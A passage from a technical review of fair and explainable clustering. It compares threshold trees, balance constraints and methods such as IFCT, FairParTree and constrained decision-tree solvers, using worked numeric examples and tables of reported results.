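Group g's share of the points below the threshold θ equals its overall share r_g exactly when F_g(θ) = F(θ), and its share of the points above θ then equals r_g too. So a cut is fair exactly when every group has the same proportion of its members below the threshold. If two groups are equally large and 60% of the first but only 30% of the second fall below, the first group makes up two-thirds of the lower side and about 36% of the upper side.

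If one group tends to score higher on a feature across its whole range, a smaller proportion of that group falls below any threshold, so no useful cut on that feature is exactly fair. But a feature can depend on group membership and still allow a fair cut. For example, if two groups have the same average score on a questionnaire but one group's scores are more spread out, a cut at the average can put half of each group on each side. Dropping every feature that depends on group membership would rule out that cut.

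If a tree has one leaf per cluster and every cluster must be fair, then every cut must be fair too. The people at any node are the people in the leaves below it, and, as with fairlets, combining fair sets gives a fair set. Later cuts therefore can't repair an unfair first cut. The same argument holds for limits on group shares. A rule about the composition of the clusters thus also restricts which features the tree can use, which connects the two approaches that Frost and colleagues proposed.

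A tree can have unfair leaves even if its first cut is fair. In the earlier example of the firm with two sites and two shifts, a cut on site is perfectly fair, but a second cut on shift separates the sexes. Small imbalances can also add up. If the averages of women and men differ by 0.3 standard deviations on a bell-shaped feature, a cut halfway between them puts about 56% of one sex and 44% of the other below it. With equal numbers of women and men, each side of the cut is then about 56% one sex, well within limits of 40% to 62.5%. But after three such cuts, on features unrelated to one another within each sex, one leaf is about 67% one sex, which is over the limit.

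Small clusters of extreme scorers are harder to balance than large ones. On the same feature, the lower-scoring sex makes up 44% of the people above the halfway point, but only 39% of those more than one standard deviation above it and 33% of those more than two.

### Three leaves for two clusters

Now suppose the women are at 0 and 1, the men are at 10 and 11, and the analyst wants two clusters. No two people have the same record, so a fair tree exists, but it needs more than two leaves.

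| Leaves | First cluster | Second cluster | Balance | k-means cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 10, 11 | 0 | about 61 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 10 | 11 | 0 | about 61 |
| 3 | 0, 11 | 1, 10 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 0, 10 | 1, 11 | 1 | 100 |

Every tree with two leaves creates a single-sex cluster. A tree with three leaves can balance the clusters perfectly by cutting at 0.5 and 10.5 and giving the two outer leaves the same label, with an objective value of 101. The lowest objective value for a balanced clustering is 100, but reaching it takes four leaves because the clusters alternate along the line.

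When two groups are of equal size, we can check which leaves can share a cluster by counting each woman as +1 and each man as −1. A cluster is balanced when the total over its leaves is zero. The three leaves above have totals of +1, 0 and −1, so the first and third can share a cluster. ExKMC labels each leaf independently, but under a balance rule the label of one leaf depends on the labels of the others. With 16 leaves and two clusters, there are 32,767 ways to group the leaves, so a computer can try them all.

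If one feature completely separates women from men and the tree can split only on that feature, k balanced clusters need at least 2k − 1 leaves. Each cluster must include both women and men, but only one leaf can cover the gap between the two groups and contain both. The other k − 1 clusters therefore need at least two leaves each. Ten clusters, for example, need at least 19 leaves.

### What the explanation is worth

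The explanation for the outer cluster, "under 0.5 years or over 10.5 years", is short and correct, and anyone can check it against their own record. But if a job centre offered placements only to that cluster, the woman with one year of employment would miss out, though she would have qualified with half a year less or almost ten years more. It is hard to think of a service that suits people at both extremes and nobody in between.

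When ExKMC added a third leaf to the tree for the six jobseekers, the two leaves with the same label contained fairly similar people. Here, though, the two people who are furthest apart share a label.

The tree is only part of the problem. Both clusters in the three-leaf tree average 5.5 years, so their total cost is 101, the same as for a single cluster of all four people. Even the best balanced clustering reduces that cost by only 1, because almost all the variation in this feature is between the sexes, which balanced clusters can't separate. The tree's odd rule at least makes this visible, which a list of cluster labels would not.

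### Ways out of the conflict

The easiest solution is to split on another feature. For the first four jobseekers, "support ≤ 2 hours" gives a balanced tree with two leaves, and for the six jobseekers "hours ≤ 3" does the same. If no feature allows a fair cut, the analyst has to give something up.

One option is to accept approximate balance. The cut with 60% of one group and 30% of the other below it has a balance of 0.5, so it meets any minimum of 0.5 or lower. This works when the groups overlap, but not for the women at 0 and 1 and the men at 10 and 11, because every tree with two leaves has a balance of 0. Jiang and colleagues use one leaf per cluster and penalise imbalance instead of forbidding it.

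Another option is a lottery within each leaf. With two women at 0 and two men at 10, the analyst could draw one person at random from each leaf for the first cluster. The result is always balanced, and people with identical records have identical chances. The explanation then includes both the tree's rule and the random draw.

A lottery can make the rule pointless, however. Suppose people below the threshold join the first cluster with probability p, and people above it with probability q. With 60% of one group and 30% of the other below, the two equally large groups have the same expected share of the first cluster only if

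0.6p + 0.4q = 0.3p + 0.7q

which means p = q. The same is true of any single unfair cut, so exact fairness turns the assignment into a pure lottery that ignores the feature. If approximate balance is enough, the feature can still count for something. Setting p to two-thirds and q to one-third gives an expected balance of about 0.81.

More leaves allow more possible lotteries, but the rules may again be strange. Suppose a feature divides one group 50%, 30% and 20% over three leaves, and an equally large group 20%, 30% and 50%. Exact fairness then requires the two outer leaves to assign points to a given cluster with the same probability, and only the middle leaf can use a different one.

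The analyst can also let the tree ask about the protected attribute. For the people at 0, 1, 10 and 11, the tree would first ask about sex, then cut the women at 0.5 and the men at 10.5. This produces the best balanced clustering, at a cost of 100, and the explanation is easy to understand: the first cluster has the people with less employment than is typical for their own sex. More generally, cutting each group at its own median always gives a fair split, unless too many people are tied. (It wouldn't help the two women at 0, who have the same sex as well as the same employment record.)

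The drawback of splitting on sex is that a woman and a man with five years of employment each would go to different clusters. Chierichetti and colleagues start from a doctrine that rules out this explicit use of a protected attribute. In the three-leaf tree, sex affects only the choice of thresholds, so people with the same employment record go to the same cluster. Quota methods can also assign people by sex, but a tree that splits on sex does so openly, so the people affected can object.

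### Finding out whether a small fair tree exists

An analyst who already has a fair clustering can use the polynomial-time algorithm in *How to find a good explanation for clustering?* (Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and colleagues, 2023) to test whether a tree with one leaf per cluster explains it. In essence, the algorithm looks for a cut that separates some clusters from others without splitting any, then repeats the search on both sides. The clustering that pairs 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 fails at the first step because every cut splits at least one pair.

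When the test fails, they propose leaving out as few people as possible so that a tree explains the rest. Their fast algorithm leaves out at most k − 1 times as many people as necessary. In the example, leaving out the man at 10 lets a cut at 0.5 separate the woman at 0 from the other two, but he balanced her cluster. In a fair clustering, the people left out may often be those whom the clustering algorithm moved to fill a quota, and they have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

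Bandyapadhyay and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost tree with k leaves in roughly (4nd)^k time for n people and d features. There are at most 4^k tree shapes, and each of the k − 1 cuts has at most nd useful thresholds. An exhaustive search could also find the best fair tree by counting each group's members in every leaf and rejecting trees that break the fairness limits. For 1,000 people and ten features, it would have to check at most 200 million trees for three clusters, which is feasible, but that maximum exceeds 10³⁹ for ten clusters.

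Gupta and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree with an objective value below about (½ ln k) times that of the best k-leaf tree. Adding fairness constraints can't make the worst case easier, because constraints loose enough to allow every clustering leave the original problem unchanged.

Shati and colleagues search for trees under a different kind of constraint, which requires two particular people to share a cluster (a must-link) or to be in different clusters (a cannot-link). The analyst fixes the depth of the tree, and several leaves may belong to the same cluster. The method turns the problem into true-or-false statements, such as "this node splits on feature 2" and "person 7 goes left here", and logical rules that connect them. A solver then looks for a tree that satisfies every constraint while keeping the largest distance within a cluster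 small and the smallest distance between clusters large. Given enough time, it can also prove that no tree of that depth satisfies every constraint.

In one experiment, Shati and colleagues drew 20 random sets of constraints for each dataset, with half as many constraints as data points. All the constraints agreed with the known classes. The table shows how many of the 20 sets the solver could satisfy.

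| Dataset | Clusters | Depth 2 (4 leaves) | Depth 3 (8 leaves) | Depth 4 (16 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Seeds | 3 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Spam | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, eight leaves were never enough to describe two clusters that met the constraints.

An analyst can enforce balance with a set of must-links, though not with a single pairwise constraint, because balance is a property of whole clusters. Pairing every woman with a man, as the fairlet method does, and adding a must-link for each pair makes every cluster balanced. The choice of pairs affects the size of the tree. For the people at 0, 1, 10 and 11, both possible pairings have a total distance of 20, but one needs three leaves and the other four. With two equal groups, this method uses half as many constraints as people, the same ratio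 as in the experiment. It would probably need deeper trees, though, because the people it links may have very different features, while must-links based on known classes mostly join similar people.

*Interpretable and Constrained Machine Learning via Combinatorial Optimization* (Shati, 2025) adds soft constraints, which the solver tries to satisfy but may break. This allowed the solver to take on more constraints and still return a tree, and most variants usually satisfied over 90% of them. *Optimal Decision Trees for Interpretable and Constrained Clustering* (Shati, Song and colleagues, 2025) also treats constraint satisfaction as an extra objective. For fairness, 90% may not be enough. If ten of a hundred woman–man pairs are broken and the ten women form their own cluster, that cluster has a balance of 0.

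Fairness constraints are more established for trees that predict a recorded outcome. The software package *ODTlearn* (2023) includes optimal fair classification trees, for example.

### The combined price

There seems to be no published bound on the combined price of fairness and explainability, meaning the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best fair threshold tree and the cost of the best clustering of any kind. With one leaf per cluster, no finite bound is possible, because some datasets have a fair clustering but no fair tree. With unlimited leaves and no identical records, a tree can reproduce the best fair clustering, so the combined price equals the price of fairness alone. A useful bound would have to show how the cost falls as the number of leaves grows.

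Multiplying the separate factors for explainability and fairness does not give such a bound. For the people at 0, 1, 10 and 11, a two-leaf tree matches the k-means clusters exactly, so explainability alone leaves the k-means objective at its minimum. Fairness alone multiplies it by 100, so the product of the two factors is 100. But the best fair tree with three leaves has an objective 101 times the minimum.

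The existing proofs are also hard to adapt, because they rely on cuts between the centres of a reference clustering that assigns each person to the nearest centre. In the balanced clustering that needs three leaves, both centres are at 5.5, so no cut can separate them. In the one that needs four, the centres are at 5 and 6. Given those centres, IMM has to cut between them, which puts both women in one cluster and both men in the other. To keep the balance, a tree-building algorithm has to count the members of each group as it chooses its cuts.

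## How well do trees built to be both fair and explainable work?

The Interpretable Fair Clustering Tree (IFCT), from Jiang and colleagues, scores each possible cut by how similar the people on each side are and how much each group's share of that side differs from its share of the whole dataset. It does this without using a reference clustering.

### A penalty for uneven leaves

IFCT tries to minimise

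Σ over leaves v of [ compactness loss of v + λ × gap of v ]

For numerical features, the compactness loss is the sum of squared distances between the leaf's points and their average, so the total over all leaves is the k-means cost. The gap is the absolute difference between each protected group's share of the leaf and its share of the whole dataset, summed over the groups. With several protected attributes, IFCT normally averages their gaps. The analyst chooses λ, the weight on fairness.

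The tree grows greedily.

1. Start with everyone in one leaf.
2. In every leaf, try each cut on each feature and find the one that improves the objective most.
3. Make the best of these cuts.
4. Repeat until the tree has k leaves, one for each cluster.

Of the four jobseekers, the women are at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and the men are at (10, 0) and (10, 4). Splitting by employment gives a compactness loss of 16. Each leaf then contains only one sex, while the whole group is half women and half men, so each leaf's gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the objective is 16 + 2λ. Splitting by support hours gives a loss of 100 and no gap. IFCT therefore switches from employment to support hours once λ exceeds 42.

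That number means little by itself, because it depends on the units and on how many people there are.

| Data | IFCT splits by support when λ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Employment in months | 7,192 |
| Employment in years | 42 |
| Employment in blocks of 2.5 years | 0 |
| Employment in years, 1,000 people with each record | 42,000 |

The result in the last row occurs because the compactness loss is summed over people, while the gap depends only on proportions. Jiang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 for every dataset. With 4,000 jobseekers, IFCT would still separate the sexes completely at that setting.

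Standardising the features does not solve this. On standardised data, the compactness loss before any cut equals the number of people times the number of features, which is about 3,200 for the smallest dataset and 660,000 for the largest. A leaf with a gap of 0.5 adds 5,000 to the objective in both cases, which is more than the entire initial loss for the smallest dataset but less than 1% of it for the largest. Dividing the compactness loss by its value before the first cut would make λ comparable across datasets of different sizes, though the choice of units for each feature would still matter.

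The penalty does help when several cuts are about equally good. For the six jobseekers, four cuts tied at a k-means cost of 117, and nothing in IMM favored the two that gave each cluster as many women as men. With any λ above zero, IFCT picks one of those two.

But a higher λ can reduce the total gap without improving the balance, and it can make the clusters much worse. With the women at 0 and 1 and the men at 10 and 11, every tree with two leaves has a balance of 0. When λ is low, IFCT separates the sexes, which gives a k-means cost of 1 and a total gap of 2. Once λ exceeds 89.5, it puts one person alone and the other three together. The total gap falls to 1.33 because the leaf of three is partly mixed, but the k-means cost rises to about 61.

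### Rules about categories

IFCT also accepts categorical features, such as occupation, without turning them into numbers. In each leaf, the loss on a categorical feature is the number of people who do not have the most common value in that leaf. A cut can split the values into any two groups, so a feature with 12 values allows 2,047 different cuts.

This freedom can lead to odd rules. Suppose a dataset contains ten nurses, ten secretaries, ten builders and ten drivers. Nine of the nurses and nine of the secretaries are women, while nine of the builders and nine of the drivers are men. Grouping nurses with secretaries gives a loss of 10 in each leaf, and so does grouping nurses with builders, because any two different jobs count as equally far apart. Only the second grouping balances the sexes, so on this feature alone the tree will use the rule "nurse or builder" for any λ above zero. The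 rule is short and produces a fair cluster, but it is hard to see what nurses and builders have in common.

To combine numerical and categorical features, Jiang and colleagues rescale the categorical loss so that it counts in proportion to the number of categorical features. The scaling factor is also proportional to the numerical loss, so for data with only categorical features it would be zero, and IFCT would rely only on the gap.

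### Growing first and pruning later

Jiang and colleagues offer a variant, IFCT-P, that does not need λ. It grows a very large tree using compactness alone, until each leaf holds a single person or cannot be split further. It then prunes the tree back to k leaves. Pruning at a node D replaces everything below it with a single leaf, and the algorithm repeatedly chooses the node with the largest

pruning gain = average gap of the leaves below D − gap of D

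It skips any node whose removal would leave fewer than k leaves.

For the four jobseekers, the algorithm first cuts on employment, because that reduces the squared distances most. It then cuts each side on support, which gives four leaves with one person each and a gap of 1. Pruning at the top would have the highest gain, since the group as a whole has no gap, but it would leave only one cluster. The algorithm has to prune the two lower nodes instead, which leaves one cluster of women and one of men.

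The same thing happens on every dataset when k = 2. A pruned tree with two leaves contains only the first cut, which IFCT-P chooses without using group information, so fairness has no influence on the result. With more clusters, pruning can affect which later cuts remain, but the first cut always stays.

### What the tests show

Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on three real datasets and two synthetic datasets of points in the plane. One real dataset has 4,108 bank customers, with marital status as the protected attribute. The other two have 2,907 hepatitis C records (HCV) and 30,000 credit card customers, both with sex as the protected attribute. They compared the two versions with methods including five fair ones that don't produce rules and three tree methods that ignore fairness (IMM, ExKMC and Shallow, which favours short trees).

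The table gives each method's lowest group share (the smallest share that any group has in any cluster), followed by its accuracy (agreement with known classes). Both measures are the same as in the tests of FUFS. VFC is one of the fair methods without rules.

| Dataset | Clusters | IMM | Shallow | VFC | IFCT | IFCT-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.075 / 0.900 | 0.104 / 0.859 | 0.102 / 0.647 | 0.100 / 0.718 | 0.105 / 0.719 |
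| HCV | 5 | 0 / 0.829 | 0 / 0.831 | 0.375 / 0.293 | 0.386 / 0.367 | 0.263 / 0.424 |
| Credit card | 2 | 0.392 / 0.703 | 0.392 / 0.701 | 0.386 / 0.541 | 0.394 / 0.698 | 0.393 / 0.703 |
| Synthetic | 4 | 0.439 / 0.977 | 0.438 / 0.912 | 0.463 / 0.836 | 0.485 / 0.776 | 0.440 / 0.713 |
| Synthetic | 10 | 0.397 / 0.783 | 0.408 / 0.777 | 0.467 / 0.704 | 0.480 / 0.545 | 0.444 / 0.531 |

IFCT's best result is on HCV, where all three fairness-blind trees produced at least one single-sex cluster. The lowest share of either sex in any IFCT cluster was 38.6%. This is close to the maximum possible, because IFCT's two fairness scores together imply that the smaller sex makes up about 39% of the data. IFCT-P fell between IFCT and the fairness-blind trees, at 26.3%.

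The fall in accuracy, from about 0.83 to 0.367, may overstate the loss in quality, because accuracy can be high simply when one large cluster matches one common diagnosis. Normalised mutual information is harder to inflate in this way. On that measure, IFCT scored 0.175, about the same as IMM (0.169) and Shallow (0.185), though well below ExKMC (0.288), which had ten leaves. The zeros may also exaggerate the bias in the ordinary trees. A cluster with one person in it always has a lowest share of 0, so a single outlier could produce a zero, and the paper doesn't report cluster sizes.

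On the credit card data, every method that finished scored between 0.386 and 0.394. The less common sex makes up just under 40% of these customers, so the ordinary trees were already almost perfectly balanced and IFCT had almost no bias to remove. Normalised mutual information was at most 0.002 for every method, so the clusters were almost unrelated to who defaulted.

The bank and credit card tests also happen to isolate the effect of the fairness penalty. Both have two clusters, so IFCT-P makes a single cut chosen only for compactness, as IFCT would with λ = 0. Compared with IFCT-P, IFCT raised the lowest share from 0.393 to 0.394 on the credit card data and lowered it from 0.105 to 0.100 on the bank data. Jiang and colleagues write that both versions have clear fairness advantages over the ordinary trees on all the datasets, but on the bank data Shallow was slightly fairer than IFCT. They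 also point out that IFCT-P was the most accurate of the fair methods on all three real datasets, but it did not use fairness on the bank and credit card data.

The accuracy comparison has another weakness. Most of the competing methods accept only numbers, so Jiang and colleagues gave them 10 of the 19 bank features and 14 of the 22 credit card features. They could have turned each category into a yes-or-no column, which would have let k-means and the ordinary trees use every feature. HCV has only numerical features, so that comparison is more even.

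Jiang and colleagues assigned each point in the synthetic datasets to a protected group by a coin flip, so the features carry no information about the groups and any imbalance in a cluster is due to chance. A cluster of 100 people would typically be about 5 percentage points away from an even split. On the four-cluster data, IFCT raised the lowest share from IMM's 0.439 to 0.485 by choosing cuts that evened out those particular coin flips, but accuracy fell from 0.977 to 0.776. If the same tree sorted new points from the same source, it would still be less accurate than IMM's tree but no more balanced.

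When Jiang and colleagues raised λ from 100 to a million, both fairness measures improved and both accuracy measures fell markedly, as expected. IFCT was among the three fastest fair methods on every dataset. IFCT-P slowed down more on large datasets because it has to grow the oversized tree first.

### Three protected attributes at once

IFCT can handle several protected attributes. The only other method in the study that could was *FairDen*, which is density-based. Density-based methods look for crowded regions of any shape, so they can find clusters that k-means would split. FairDen also accepts categorical data and sets aside outliers, but it produces no rules. It ran out of memory on the full credit card data, so Jiang and colleagues used a random sample of 5,000 customers.

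They ran each method once for each attribute alone, then with several together. For each attribute, the table compares the lowest group shares when a method controlled only that attribute and when it controlled all three.

| Attribute | FairDen: alone / all three | IFCT: alone / all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.395 / 0.388 | 0.396 / 0.393 |
| Education | 0.139 / 0.005 | 0.116 / 0.115 |
| Marital status | 0.452 / 0.428 | 0.457 / 0.456 |

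With all three attributes, one of FairDen's clusters was left with almost no members of one education group, while IFCT's scores barely changed. (The paper gives IFCT's average over the three as 0.315, but the individual scores average 0.321.) This could mean that IFCT balances competing demands well, or equally that the penalty made little difference and IFCT returned nearly the same cut each time. The credit card data has two clusters, so the whole tree is a single cut, and on the full data ordinary trees were already balanced by sex. The test did not include an ordinary tree on the same sample, which would have shown which explanation is right.

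### FairParTree

A second fair tree appeared a few months before IFCT, at a conference in Istanbul in July 2025 (dblp, *3rd xAI 2025*). In *Balancing fairness and interpretability in clustering with FairParTree*, Landi, Guidotti and colleagues (2026) build fairness constraints into a clustering method based on decision trees. They aim to keep the clusters from disproportionately disadvantaging any group, and the path through the tree gives a rule explaining each assignment. They report that FairParTree performs well on fairness, interpretability and clustering quality across datasets of different sizes.

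FairParTree seems to build on earlier work by some of the same people. *Interpretable data partitioning through tree-based clustering methods* (Guidotti, Landi and colleagues, 2023) proposed shallow trees with short split conditions, which did better than both traditional and interpretable methods on standard measures and running time. Guidotti and colleagues also report that human participants in a case study found the trees useful. Jiang and colleagues draw the trees that IFCT and IFCT-P produced on HCV and call them easy to follow, but they did not test this with readers.

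FairParTree and IFCT both address fairness while building the tree. This is better than adjusting the clusters afterwards, because the tree's rules would be false for anyone moved to fill a quota. Landi and colleagues describe fairness as a constraint, whereas IFCT uses a penalty that a large enough gain in compactness can always outweigh. Jiang and colleagues did not compare IFCT with FairParTree, so their results don't show which gives fairer or more compact clusters.

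### Clusters that share a value

*Balancing the Tradeoff Between Clustering Value and Interpretability* (Saisubramanian, Galhotra and Zilberstein, 2020) approaches readability without trees. Its opening example is a planner who clusters districts in Kenya to decide on sanitation policy, using data on population, age, gender, location and sanitation. If a cluster mixes districts where few people have a latrine with districts where most do, the planner can't tell what policy the cluster needs. So the planner chooses a feature of interest, and at least a fraction β of the districts in every cluster must share the same value for that feature.

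The main algorithm starts from an ordinary k-centre clustering and repeatedly repairs the least uniform cluster. It can merge that cluster with a nearby one that has more members with the majority value, then split the result again by its two most common values. Alternatively, it can move out members with minority values, starting with those farthest from the centre.

For β = 1, a simpler method works. If the feature has four values and the planner wants five clusters, one value gets two clusters and the others get one each. The algorithm tries all four possibilities, runs k-centre separately among the districts with each value, and keeps the best result. The largest distance from a district to its cluster's centre is then at most twice that in the best perfectly uniform clustering. With 50 clusters, however, the algorithm has to try 18,424 possibilities. For lower values of β, Saisubramanian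 and colleagues prove a bound only for cases where the two merged clusters belong together in the best solution. In those cases, a single repair step worsens the objective by at most ten times the optimum.

The tests used four datasets, including Adult, where the features of interest were age and income. With five clusters, the k-centre objective was within a factor of five of its value for ordinary clustering in most cases. A cluster's label lists every value held by at least 20% of its members, so uniform clusters have short labels, such as "over 40 and paid more than $50,000".

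Such a label describes a cluster but doesn't fully explain who is in it. At β = 0.8, it can be false for up to a fifth of the members. With five clusters and four values, at least two clusters have the same majority value, so the label can't explain why someone is in one and not the other. In a threshold tree, every member of a cluster meets the conditions that define it, and no one outside the cluster does.

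### Why uniformity can work against balance

Whether uniform clusters are fair depends on which feature is uniform. For the four jobseekers, requiring equal support hours within each cluster puts one woman and one man in each, while requiring equal years of employment completely separates the sexes.

Weaker proxies limit balance proportionately less. In the earlier example of care hours, eight of ten women and two of ten men are carers. If clusters are perfectly uniform, carers are grouped only with other carers, 80% of whom are women. Dividing the carers into more clusters can't help, because if one cluster is less than 80% women, another must be more than 80%.

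Allowing some exceptions quickly improves balance. With two clusters of ten, each swap of a woman with care duties for a man without them makes both clusters less uniform and more balanced.

| Share with the same care hours | First cluster | Second cluster | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 women, 2 men | 2 women, 8 men | 0.25 |
| 90% | 7 women, 3 men | 3 women, 7 men | 0.43 |
| 80% | 6 women, 4 men | 4 women, 6 men | 0.67 |
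| 70% | 5 women, 5 men | 5 women, 5 men | 1 |

These are the most balanced clusters possible at each level, so perfect balance requires accepting labels that are wrong for at least 30% of the people in some cluster. Trees face a strict version of the same conflict because everyone in a leaf gave the same answer to every question on the way there. When every cluster has one leaf, each cut therefore has to be fair by itself.

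### Learning the rule from examples

The methods so far require someone to write down a fairness rule and a threshold. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Learning to Generate Fair Clusters from Demonstrations*, try to infer both from an expert who clusters a few people at a time. They worry that a designer may choose a rule that happens to look right on test data from California but gives skewed clusters in Texas.

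The algorithm has a list of possible rules, including one that limits each group's share of every cluster. Another requires each cluster to have about the same number of people with a certain trait, as when dividing specialists among teams. A third is the uniformity rule. The algorithm merges the expert's examples into k clusters, joining the closest first. For each rule and feature, it then finds the threshold those clusters satisfy. Finally, it clusters the full dataset under each resulting constraint and keeps the result that agrees with the expert on the most pairs of people.

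Merging the examples first matters because a small example can suggest the opposite of the real rule. Suppose the expert's clusters each have as many red people as blue, but one example shows two red people in one cluster and a third in another. That example alone would suggest that each cluster should have a single colour.

Galhotra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a number of random examples proportional to log n is enough to find the threshold to within a small error, provided the expert names each person's cluster. If the expert shows only who belongs together, the proof also requires everyone in the examples to be closer to every member of their own cluster than to anyone in another cluster. They argue that real clusters are often well separated, but fair ones may not be. In the balanced clustering of the four jobseekers, each woman is 10 away from the man in her cluster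 and only 4 away from the other woman. The condition therefore tends to fail when fairness changes the clusters.

In tests on three datasets with five clusters, the algorithm found the right threshold each time. It took about a minute, while trying every threshold took 100 minutes or more. A program stood in for the expert, sampling five people at a time from clusters made under a known rule. When the program was four times as likely to pick a blue person as a red one, the inferred threshold was wrong. In a cluster with equal numbers of both, reds would make up only about a fifth of the people sampled this way, so an expert who overlooks a minority would lead the algorithm to overlook it too.

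Galhotra and colleagues may also have made the first attempt at clusters that are both fair and readable. On 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, they formed perfectly uniform clusters and then moved people until members of an occupation group were spread evenly. A greedy version of their algorithm recovered these clusters from fewer than 25 examples, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 for correctly identifying which people belong together. The algorithm can therefore imitate such a clustering, but the result doesn't show how readable the clusters remained after the moves, and the fairness rule concerned occupation, not sex or race.

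### Which methods have guarantees

Jiang and colleagues analyse IFCT's running time but prove no limit on its clustering cost or on how unbalanced its leaves can be. Landi and colleagues support FairParTree with experiments. Proven guarantees so far come from methods that handle only part of the problem.

| Method | What it explains | What is proven |
|---|---|---|
| IFCT and IFCT-P | Every assignment, with one leaf per cluster | Running time only |
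| Saisubramanian and colleagues, β = 1 | One shared value per cluster | k-centre cost at most twice the best uniform clustering |
| Galhotra and colleagues | Depends on the inferred rule | Threshold nearly right if examples are random and name the clusters |
| Shati and colleagues | Every assignment, with a tree of fixed depth | Every must-link and cannot-link holds, or no such tree exists |
| Vakilian | Nothing | Exact pairwise fairness, with a bound on expected cost |

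The trees of Shati and colleagues come closest to offering both kinds of guarantee, since must-links can enforce balance, though perhaps only with a deep tree. *Fair, Polylog-Approximate Low-Cost Hierarchical Clustering* (Knittel, Springer and colleagues, 2023) proved a cost bound for fair hierarchies of nested clusters. These hierarchies record which clusters contain which, but they don't give rules about features.

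Work published in 2026 has mostly advanced either fairness or explainability. Vakilian also builds trees, but they organise the cluster centres and do not split on people's features. Every run of that algorithm is exactly fair, and only the clustering cost varies. The lowest cost from seven runs has at least a 99% chance of being no more than twice the bound on the average cost. The fair k-means methods of Mantuano and colleagues also enforce firm fairness limits, but without a tree. If the analyst sets the tolerance very low, there may be no solution for the chosen number of clusters.

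*Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees* (Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a question have more than two answers, which keeps trees shallow. The method first divides each numerical feature into ranges with one-dimensional k-means, then uses binary linear optimisation to find the best tree. On four public datasets, its trees were more accurate than existing ones. It has no fairness term, but it should be possible to add limits on group shares, because they are linear in the number of people in each leaf.

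The ranges would need attention first. For the women at 0 and 1 and the men at 10 and 11, dividing the values into two ranges with k-means puts the only boundary between the sexes. The fair tree with three leaves needs boundaries at 0.5 and 10.5, which the optimiser would not be able to use.

For two clusters with one leaf each, a simpler method would find the best fair tree without tuning λ. IFCT already tries every cut at the first step, so an analyst could discard the cuts that break a chosen limit on group shares and pick the one that gives the most compact clusters from the rest. If no cuts remain, no two-leaf tree meets the limit. The bank and credit card tests could both have used this method.

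## When does a balanced cluster help the people in it?

Discarding every cut that breaks a limit on group shares controls who is in each cluster, but people care about what happens to them afterwards, such as how far they travel, which adverts they see and whether they get a placement. Dickerson and colleagues argue that research on fair clustering has mostly ignored these effects. In their model, a person's benefit depends on their distance from their cluster's centre and on the outcome attached to that cluster. They know of only one earlier formulation that measures benefit. Most papers report the price of fairness, which measures only the increase in clustering cost.

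### One rule for two regions

In one of their examples, a planner opens four centres in two regions that are far apart. Both regions have equal numbers of two groups. In the first region the groups live far from each other, and in the second they live close together. Suppose the centres are schools and a pupil's benefit is

(3 − distance to school in km) + 3 × balance of the school

A perfectly mixed school is then worth as much as a journey 3 km shorter. Mixing the schools in the first region results in journeys of 7 km.

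| Schools | Benefit in region 1 | Benefit in region 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced everywhere | at most −1 | at most 5 | at most 2 |
| Lowest cost everywhere | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Balanced only in region 2 | 2 | at least 4 | at least 3 |

Both groups do best when the planner mixes schools only where mixing adds little travel. A rule that every cluster must be balanced would require mixing in both regions. But if a mixed school were worth more than 6 km of travel, balancing both regions would be best. So the example shows that balance can do harm, not that it usually does.

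The burden of balancing can also fall on one group. For the six jobseekers, the analyst can balance the k-means clusters by moving either B, a woman, or D, a man. If B moves, the women's average squared distance is 32 and the men's is 16, and these figures swap if D moves. The price of fairness is the same in both cases. Dickerson and colleagues note that papers almost never measure this price separately for each group.

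Later steps can add to the harm. Analysts often flag people who are far from their cluster's centre as anomalies. If a balanced clustering assigns members of one group to distant centres, that group will get most of the flags. Analysts also fit a separate simple model to each cluster, which works because the members are alike. Dickerson and colleagues illustrate a case where three straight-line classifiers, one for each ordinary cluster, make no errors, while balanced clusters mix people who need different lines.

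### When equal shares are enough

*Representativity Fairness in Clustering* (2020) gives the usual defence of balance: if the clusters represent the groups equally, later uses of them are likely to treat the groups fairly. For one kind of use, this is exactly true. Suppose everyone in cluster c receives the same benefit v(c). Group g's average benefit is then

Σ over clusters c of (proportion of group g placed in c) × v(c)

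Perfect balance puts the same proportion of every group in each cluster, so the average benefit is equal across groups whatever the benefits are. The analyst doesn't need to know what the clusters are for, which helps when several departments will use them.

The argument works for allocating places on a course that would suit anyone, or for deciding who sees adverts for better-paid jobs. Balance also makes sense when mixing is the aim, as with school classes or project teams. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* suggests electoral precincts as a case where proportional representation might matter most.

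A balanced cluster fails the people in it when they need different things. Suppose a clinic has 50 women and 50 men, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men need a specialist who can see 40 people. If the clinic requires equal numbers of each sex, ten men who don't need the specialist will take the places of ten women who do. Dickerson and colleagues make a similar objection to the papers by Chierichetti and colleagues and by Backurs and colleagues, which tested balanced clustering on hospital records of diabetes patients. Differences between groups in such records can be medically informative, and balanced clusters may hide them.

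*Whither Fair Clustering?* (Deepak P, 2020) had already proposed using knowledge of downstream processes, and Kleindessner and colleagues had argued that an analyst should judge fairness at the end of the pipeline and tune the clustering accordingly. That is the better approach when the analyst knows the pipeline, but analysts often don't.

*Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (2021) offers a partial remedy. The analyst sets the highest acceptable clustering cost, and the algorithm then makes the clusters as fair as it can within that limit. A tight enough limit would prevent 7 km journeys, but the method still doesn't measure how members benefit from their cluster.

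### Cost fairness

If distance is the main burden, it is more natural to compare distances than head counts. Cost fairness minimises the average cost of whichever group is worst off:

max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) × Σ over people x in g of ‖x − c(x)‖² ]

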